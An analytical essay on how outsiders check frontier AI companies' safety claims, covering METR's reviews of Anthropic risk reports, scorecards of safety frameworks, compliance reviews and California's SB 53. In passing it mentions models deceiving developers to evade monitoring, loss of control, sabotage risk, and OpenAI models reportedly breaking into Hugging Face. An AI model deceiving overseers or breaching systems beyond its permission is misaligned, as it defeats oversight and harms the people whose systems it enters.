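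Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned against relying on this kind of judgment. She argued that the science of how people might lose control of AI is still young, that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody can develop proper safety standards from opaque judgments. Her argument applies well to METR's assessment, because other researchers can't find mistakes in an analysis they can't see or improve its method.

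Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get an assessment at all. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information. That seems a reasonable compromise between publishing everything and trusting one evaluator, because a second group could check METR's reasoning without giving the details to competitors.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's arguments about risk for a year. METR (2025) examined a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained more evidence by asking questions. Both organizations revised their documents several times as a result. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluators again read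 an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. They thought Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly on the whole, but that more analysis would have helped in some places.

In both cases, METR checked an argument that Anthropic had already written. In the autumn of 2026, METR also made its own estimate from the company's data, which is much more work but depends less on how the company frames the question.

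In a May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. But it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only that evidence. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey.

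METR's larger objection to the reasoning was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, when research might speed up substantially well before that. It recommended that Anthropic report more evidence that would reveal such a speedup early. The August report included leading indicators, one of which METR used to calculate the 1.97. Whether or not Anthropic added them because of the review, they made the August report easier to challenge than the first.

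METR also reviewed another section of the August report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, under different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed the review to appear without redactions.

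That review isn't more trustworthy than the one on automated research just because it has no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues saw much less of what Anthropic knew, so they had less confidential information to disclose and fewer chances to notice if a public statement overstated the evidence.

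## Scoring companies from public documents

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, but most people who want to judge an AI company can use only what it publishes. In 2023, ahead of the first international summit on AI safety, one group of researchers compared companies' statements with 42 recommended practices. A year later, when only four companies had a frontier safety policy, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that each policy be graded from A to F on seven criteria, such as whether it would still work if a test missed a danger. They warned that graders might disagree because many of the criteria are hard to measure. They gave all seven the same weight, though they doubted that the criteria matter equally.

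### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, went into much more detail. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, they scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other risky industries. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

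| Dimension | What it covers | Highest score | Median | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding dangers and working out how they could cause harm | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and its thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
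| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and what the public learns | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

Each criterion has a checklist. A policy gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

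Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, which was also the median, and xAI and NVIDIA each got 16%. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) scored lowest. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's policy, so G42's score is weaker evidence than the others.

A company that copied the best passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, probably because companies could borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banks and airlines but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, the best passages combined reach only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to analyze AI risks well.

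All twelve policies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, a criterion that matters for reviews like METR's. METR controlled its own conclusions at Anthropic in 2026, though none of the policies the study scored promised this.

### How wording becomes a score

One of the criteria concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. A policy must state a tolerance for each kind of danger, but can do so in words, for example by describing an outcome. Three companies' scores show what earned points:

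| Company | What the policy offers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each danger, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 75% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but no tolerance for loss of control | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined, and no tolerance for misalignment | 10% |

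Google could have raised its score by saying how many deaths count as severe, without changing how it tests or protects its models. Meta's 75% looks generous, because a list of outcomes to prevent doesn't state how much risk of them the company would accept. Two other criteria require probabilities, and no company scored above 10% on either. A complete answer would be, for example, a limit of 1% a year on the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage.

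This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the total score, so the 65-point difference between Meta and Google on it is worth about 1.5 points overall. Meta finished one point ahead of Google, so a different reading of a single phrase could have reversed their order, though it could not have closed the gap between Anthropic and Cohere.

Other scores are open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues concluded that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and gave xAI 0% on this criterion. But xAI's limit of one in 20 restricted queries was arguably such a threshold. They may have counted it as a measure of risk instead, but xAI scored only 10% on that criterion.

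Scoring from text works better for tracking how a policy changes. For example, Google's earlier policy stated that a safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. The September 2025 version stated that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google also removed "e.g. 2x" from its description of dangerously fast AI research. It lost points for both changes, which anyone can confirm by comparing the two documents. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's practice changed too.

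### A weak text and a broken promise

A low score does not show that a company broke its policy. A vague policy is easier to keep than a precise one, which may set requirements a company can miss, such as testing deadlines. Anthropic, the only company to score 100% for specifying how often it tests its models, had earlier missed a testing deadline by three days.

The study gave OpenAI the highest score of the twelve companies for its safeguards against loss of control, partly because of its list of five claims about misaligned models. That list later counted against OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Eight of the companies scored zero on setting a standard for such safeguards, so they could not be accused of failing to meet one.

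The study also checks whether a commitment exists without judging its quality. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance with the February 2025 version of its policy, even though that policy's "uniquely enable" threshold is almost impossible to cross. A company can get credit for hiring auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

Using the same criteria for every company can also penalize those with a different focus. METR points out that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks specific to particular uses of AI instead of focusing only on catastrophes, and their low scores partly reflect that choice. Smaller developers also wrote some of the best passages, and companies outside the leading five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leading developers could learn from these passages, but a company can more easily make a promise if it is unlikely to build a model that would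 require keeping it.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

Researchers have to look beyond the policies to learn how companies behave. In November 2026, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what companies did after outsiders found problems with their models. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports containing 1,120 distinct findings. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026.

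Most of the findings were not evidence of danger, so the researchers kept only the 211 that were adverse, came from actual testing, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a safety hazard under the companies' own policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

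The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% of warnings counted as having no response may include some that companies acted on. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, is counted as not responding. For example, outsiders can't tell whether METR's May 2026 review prompted Anthropic to include leading indicators in its August risk report. Companies may avoid crediting evaluators because it means admitting that someone else found the flaw.

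The figure is still troubling, because the public can't tell whether a company has fixed a problem without announcing it. Companies say they value outside testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says such testing plays "a critical role", and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says it can help build confidence in safety claims. A company could support this testing with little effort by publishing a list of significant outside findings and its response to each, leaving out details that would help attackers. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for response and follow-up, modeled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transportation.

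Outside evaluations are also a minority of the tests that companies report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some outside evaluators received funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers much more than policies and tests. Published in July, it grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, governance and preparation for extreme risks. The institute gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

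| Company | Policy score from Stelling and colleagues | Index grade for safety policy | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No policy | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No policy | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No policy | F | F (0.47) |
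| Mistral | No policy | F | F (0.33) |

The overall grades are a poor measure of how a company applies its thresholds. xAI has a policy but finished below two companies without one, partly because it failed the domain on current harms. Reviewers in that domain cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors. Other indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though a company can reject that position and still test its models carefully.

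Small changes in the grades also deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

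The written findings are more useful than the letter grades. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on this finding. They also found that no company had run an uplift trial with human participants on the flagship model the reviewers assessed. This omission is easier to notice when comparing nine companies than when reading a single system card.

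### How far the scorers agree

The Index's experts graded the policies of the five companies that have them, and their ranking almost matches that of Stelling and colleagues, who put Meta one point ahead of Google. The two rankings are not fully independent, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though its experts did their own grading. They also read later versions of some policies, including Anthropic's, which by then had dropped the company's general commitment to pause. One reviewer thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still got the best grade.

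AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, is a more independent comparison. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference between their scores and those of other scorecards to scope, because they read only the policies, while the others also count research and testing. If both scorecards are right, Meta promised about as much in its policy as Google did, but did much less in practice.

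The scorers agree even less about how good the best companies are. Anthropic's policy earned about a third of the available points from SaferAI and a B- from the Index, partly because SaferAI measured the policies against industries with decades of experience. An outsider can conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI have more detailed policies than xAI, but not that any of these policies is good enough.

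### What the companies could reply

None of the companies appears to have responded publicly to SaferAI's scores. One likely reply is that the field is young, and that detailed rules written now may turn out to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this and say that flexible wording may suit a policy meant to help a company learn. This argument is a good defense of low scores for risk analysis, where methods are missing, but a poor defense of low scores for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer without new methods.

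Companies could also argue that scoring rewards promises they may not be able to keep. GovAI, a research organization, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice. A scoring system that gives more points for "will" than for "may" lowers a company's score when it replaces a promise it won't keep with an honest statement of doubt. But the honest statement gives the public less to rely on, so the lower score accurately measures commitment, even if the company deserves some credit for candor.

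The most awkward objection is that companies give critics more evidence against them when they disclose more. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and it said that some of this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Index then criticized OpenAI for this timing and recommended that it assess the risks of internal use earlier. Companies that did not share this information avoided that criticism, although their practices may have been worse.

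OpenAI still shared the highest grade for risk assessment, so its openness does not seem to have hurt it much with the experts. Headlines and lawsuits may hurt it more, and scorers don't control those. Scorers can at least avoid adding to the harm by scoring a missing answer no higher than an unflattering one.

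## Checking whether a company followed its own procedure

Scorecards like these cover what companies promise and publish. To find out whether a company kept its promises, someone has to compare its policy with what its staff did. Anthropic did this itself in October 2024, when it replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the old text:

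| What happened | Kind of failure | What the next version did |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | A breach, though a trivial one | Extended the interval to six months and defined it more clearly |
| Staff replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy | An ambiguity, because the text did not clearly require an amendment | Stopped specifying tests in advance |
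| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | A breach, and the most serious of the four | Replaced detailed rules on method with a general duty to match the effort attackers would make |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show a sixfold safety margin | A promise Anthropic did not know how to keep | Dropped the margin and asked for informal estimates |

The sixfold margin was meant to ensure that a model that passed its tests would stay below the danger level even if Anthropic scaled it up by a factor of six before testing again. To show this, staff had to predict how a model's abilities would grow with scale. Anthropic conceded that it could not do so with confidence and relied on past observations and rough predictions instead.

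Anthropic disclosed the missing elicitation techniques in its internal report on the tests, and thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. It concluded that all four failures posed minimal risk. That may be right, but nobody outside the company checked that conclusion or whether it had listed every failure.

### Fixing a rule by loosening it

In all four cases, Anthropic relaxed or removed the requirement it had missed. One could object that a company that can rewrite a rule after breaking it will never be out of compliance for long, but a company should arguably correct a bad rule instead of following it for appearances. Anthropic found that the three-month deadline made its teams prioritize frequent testing over good testing, and it had used the three extra days to improve its elicitation. Its best tests also changed so often that it was impractical to ask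 the board to approve each new one.

The reply is convincing for the sixfold margin, since keeping a promise that nobody could fulfill would have misled readers of the policy. It is less convincing for the deadline, because a two-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay. Each change also makes the other worse, because a company that waits longer between tests needs a wider margin. Anthropic lengthened the wait and dropped the margin in the same revision, though it still had to test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

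When Anthropic explained its 2026 policy rewrite, it wrote that it could have defined the safeguards for its higher safety levels in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Instead, it dropped its general commitment to pause. The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Openly removing a promise is better than making it meaningless, because readers can see the change, but it leaves the company just as free to do what it likes.

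Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy does little to prevent convenient revisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it can follow the rule without giving the public advance notice.

### How an outside review could work

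*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent reviewer could check whether a company followed its own policy. It does not cover whether the policy is good enough, which it calls a question of adequacy.

No type of organization is an obvious choice of reviewer. The four largest accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Testing organizations such as METR and Apollo Research know the technology but had never done a compliance review. Law firms can often use legal privilege to protect what they learn, which may encourage candor, but they also lack technical knowledge. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that different types of organizations work together, such as an accounting firm and a testing organization.

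What a reviewer can find depends on what the company lets them see. The paper describes four levels of information, which become more revealing and more sensitive:

| Level | Examples | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, public documents | Who is supposed to do what |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, process documents | Whether the process exists and left a record |
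| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, watching a process from start to finish | Whether staff follow the process in practice |
| Technical | System logs, test results, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the safeguards work as described |

The reviewer also has to turn the policy's promises into something they can check. Grading each promise as written takes the least work, but two reviewers may grade a vague promise differently. The reviewer can instead divide each promise into controls, which are specific steps that a company either takes or doesn't, and test a random sample of them. For a promise to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, Homewood and colleagues propose five controls, including assigning two employees to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter.

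A third option is to grade how well developed each process is, on a scale of one to five. For example, a company that promises to forecast when its models will reach a threshold would be at level one if it made few or no forecasts, and at level three, the usual target, if it made them consistently and used them in its decisions.

Controls make a review much more exact, but the company, or a firm it hires, writes them before the review and could make compliance easy by choosing controls the company already meets. A company could also meet a control that requires two employees to monitor a safety case, even if they do it badly.

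Homewood and colleagues describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review. In the minimal version, an accounting firm reads structural documents and grades the policy's wording, and the company announces that a review took place. The company does not delay any actions if the reviewer finds a breach. In the comprehensive version, subject experts join the accounting firm every year and use all four levels of information. The company publishes a summary, shares detailed results privately with important outsiders, and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The minimal version would be an inexpensive way for a company that has never had a review to practice, but the public would learn almost nothing from it.

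The main benefit the paper predicts is better compliance. Research on audits in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect a check, and they may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. Boards and competitors would also learn more about what companies do. Information about competitors could matter a lot for Anthropic, because its promises to delay its most capable models depend on evidence about them that it seldom has.

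Hiring an outside reviewer takes money and staff time, and it risks leaks. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers may also be lenient to keep a client, and employees may hold back information if they would all benefit from a launch or a rising valuation. The paper argues that companies can manage these problems by borrowing methods from other industries, such as tracking which files a reviewer opens and offering staff anonymous interviews. This is plausible, but the evidence comes almost entirely from outside AI, because hardly anyone had tried such a review on a frontier safety policy.

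### What Anthropic and G42 have done

Anthropic promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. Version 3.4 of the policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could check whether the right people approved a risk report, but not whether its conclusions were correct. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 instead examined the company's judgment about risk.

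As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a procedural review. Homewood and colleagues listed the commitment to these reviews in 2025, so at least one should have taken place by now. But the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result, name the reviewer or even announce that the review happened, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic kept the findings private or never commissioned the review. A one-sentence announcement confirming the review would settle this without revealing anything sensitive.

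The company also promises regular internal reviews and has to disclose notable departures from the safeguards it has described in its risk reports. For the August 2026 report, it tried a new kind of internal check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions and misstatements in the draft. The model's review took 24 minutes and described the draft as largely faithful, but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A model can search far more records in that time than a human reviewer can, but this reviewer was a Claude model checking a report about Claude models.

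Employees may be better placed than any reviewer to notice a breach. Anthropic lets them report breaches anonymously or by name, and promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. The board gets an update on these reports every quarter, whether or not Anthropic has substantiated them. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board and can choose whether to tell the public.

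Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the policy was breached, but also carries it out, approves decisions about models and interprets unclear passages. An employee who thinks the officer has misread the policy would be complaining to the person who made the decision. Anthropic partly solves this by letting staff report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. In February 2026 it also added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help with ambiguous rules.

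AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that this reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, not all illegal or improper conduct. It also found that outside research partners and testing organizations seem able to use the channel. That would be valuable, because outside testers depend less on Anthropic for their careers than its employees do.

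G42 made a broader promise in February 2025, when it announced internal governance audits and annual external reviews of its compliance. Eight months later, its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) still said the company "will conduct" the external audits and gave no results. The first annual review was not yet overdue, but the first year ended in February 2026, and G42 does not appear to have published an audit since that report.

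G42 has set up other checks, including an anonymous hotline run by an outside company. Managers who expect to depart from its general policy on responsible AI must get approval in advance. If the exception is temporary, somebody must be responsible for ending it on time. This is a good rule for any safety policy because it leaves a record of each departure for a reviewer to examine.

Most other companies promise less. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal auditors. OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls, and Anthropic has an outside certificate for information security, but these cover only one part of what the companies promise in their safety policies.

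### Dates, signatures and judgments

A reviewer can check most procedural promises against records, such as whether a company sent a report to its board, or who signed a document and when. Reviewers who disagree about how dangerous AI is should therefore still agree on whether the company kept these promises.

In April 2026, a critic tried to check one such promise from public documents. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy said that when the company publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it had to publish a discussion of that model's risks. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24 and published its discussion 42 days later, on April 7. By then, some large companies had been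 using the model for several weeks.

The critic's post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, concluded that Anthropic had probably broken the rule on public deployment, and that the 30-day rule was unclear. The dates were easy to establish, but the policy did not define public deployment, so Anthropic could argue that early access for selected companies didn't count. The 30 days began only when Anthropic made its determination, and the policy set no deadline for making one. If Anthropic made it on March 8 or later, it published on time. Anthropic had also described one risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could be read as saying the added risk was significant or that it wasn't.

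A reviewer with internal records could find out when the outside companies got access and when Anthropic made any determination. But no record can show whether a risk that is very low but has increased counts as "significant". The critic thought the details mattered little for catastrophic risk, except as evidence of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist. Anthropic revised these rules on May 26, seven weeks after the announcement, but version 3.4 still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for the determination.

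Even if a company followed its procedure perfectly, the main questions about a threshold would remain unanswered. A reviewer of Anthropic's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 could have confirmed that staff ran the uplift trial, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the determination, and that the board received it. The reviewer would not have considered whether groups of 8 to 10 people were large enough, or whether a ratio of 2.53 was too close to 2.8.

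A check could also find no problems even though a safeguard isn't running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many not well enough to stop a would-be attacker. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking, along with the logging that might have revealed the problem.

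When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used a Claude model to search the conversations for harmful biological content. Staff then read the 62 high-risk conversations that had not come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that it now thought other unknown problems of this kind were more likely.

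Approval records would have shown that Anthropic had adopted these classifiers, but might not have revealed the gap. Interviews probably would not have revealed it either, because the staff in charge did not know about it. A reviewer could have found the gap by testing the classifiers from a contractor's account, but that requires technical access, and Anthropic's promised review of its "main procedural commitments" may not include such a test.

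## Laws that hold companies to their own policies

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little except criticism. California changed that with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must now write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state can seek a fine if a developer doesn't, but the developer still decides most of what its framework promises.

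California settled on this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Lawfare, that bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and SB 53 grew out of their June 2025 report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the approach "very light-touch" in its analysis of the bill. SB 53 was still the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

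### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before are "large" and need a framework. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the section on fines applies only to large developers. These definitions may soon be out of date because computing power is a poor guide to danger. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to them every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

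The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

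This is a much lower bar than some company policies set. The bar in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law also partly settles which baseline to measure risk against, on which companies differ. It excludes the risk from information that people could find in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot would give the same answers.

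A company's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the danger from its internal use of models. But the statute doesn't set a threshold or prescribe any safeguards, so a company could choose a very high threshold and still comply.

The law is firmer about when a company must publish its results. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and it can do so in a system card. Deployment means making the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company could no longer lawfully publish its safety results weeks after a public release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is less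 clear whether Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies would count as deployment, because that depends on whether those companies were mainly testing the model or using it.

Under SB 53, a company may change its framework at any time. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to approve either. If the law had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic could still have relaxed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, as long as it explained why. A company could also change a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the change later within the 30 days. A court would then have to decide whether the company had broken the older version, which was still on its website when it released the model.

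SB 53 lets companies redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. METR negotiated a similar arrangement with Anthropic, but there METR, an outsider, could tell readers how much the missing evidence mattered, while SB 53 has the company describe its own redactions.

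Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. Internal use is the stage that outsiders find hardest to check, but the public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

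A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
- Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury.
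- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights under this law unless the theft led to someone's death or injury. Nobody appears to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI probably had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk in doing so. From January 2027, the state will publish annual figures on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies.

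SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law does not protect them if they go to journalists. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and share the reports every quarter with all officers and directors except those accused.

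If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. This protection may do more to expose broken promises than any published document. An employee could know, for example, whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had settled on its reading of the disputed sentence before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready. But the new protections cover only staff in risk-related jobs, and everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

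A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish or report what the law requires. Even for the smallest company in this group, each fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The statute doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

Only the attorney general can seek these fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can sue over retaliation. But a watchdog group that believes a company has broken its framework can only complain, as the Midas Project did about GPT-5.3-Codex. By early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect, the attorney general did not appear to have announced any enforcement action under it.

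### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months, and another promises to test them "as appropriate". If both let 14 weeks pass between tests, only the first has clearly broken the law. Likewise, a company that promises to pause development under certain conditions can violate that commitment, but a promise to "consider" a pause is almost impossible to break.

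The statute bans misleading statements but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Its duty to follow the framework has no such exception. A company that misreads its own precise rule in good faith therefore still violates that duty, which gives its lawyers another reason to replace "will" with "may".

Company policies have become vaguer since California passed SB 53, but that doesn't show that the law is responsible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the law, is vaguer than its Preparedness Framework. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, though it gave competition as its main reason. But Google had already replaced a "will" with a "may", and xAI had hedged its numerical limits, before Newsom signed the law. Companies evidently like discretion even without a regulator,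 so the law probably adds to an existing tendency.

Companies have also limited what the law covers without rewriting their older policies. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI similarly kept its Preparedness Framework. This lets a company keep experimenting with ambitious voluntary promises without risking a fine each time it falls short. But a reader who finds a firm promise in the better-known document may wrongly assume that the state can enforce it.

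The separation may not hold up in court, though. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy meets this description whatever the company calls it. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that announced it was following its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it would be in legal trouble whether or not the policy counted as a framework.

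Companies have several reasons to be precise. The attorney general can seek a fine if a framework is not a "compliant document", and a framework that barely mentions one of the ten required subjects might not qualify. A company that weakens a promise has to publish its reasons, and critics and scorers will read them. The fine is also too small to justify much evasion. A large company should worry more about the court case, in which it might have to hand over internal records, and about investors learning that it broke the law.

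These pressures work better against silence than against vagueness. A company can cover all ten subjects in sentences that commit it to very little.

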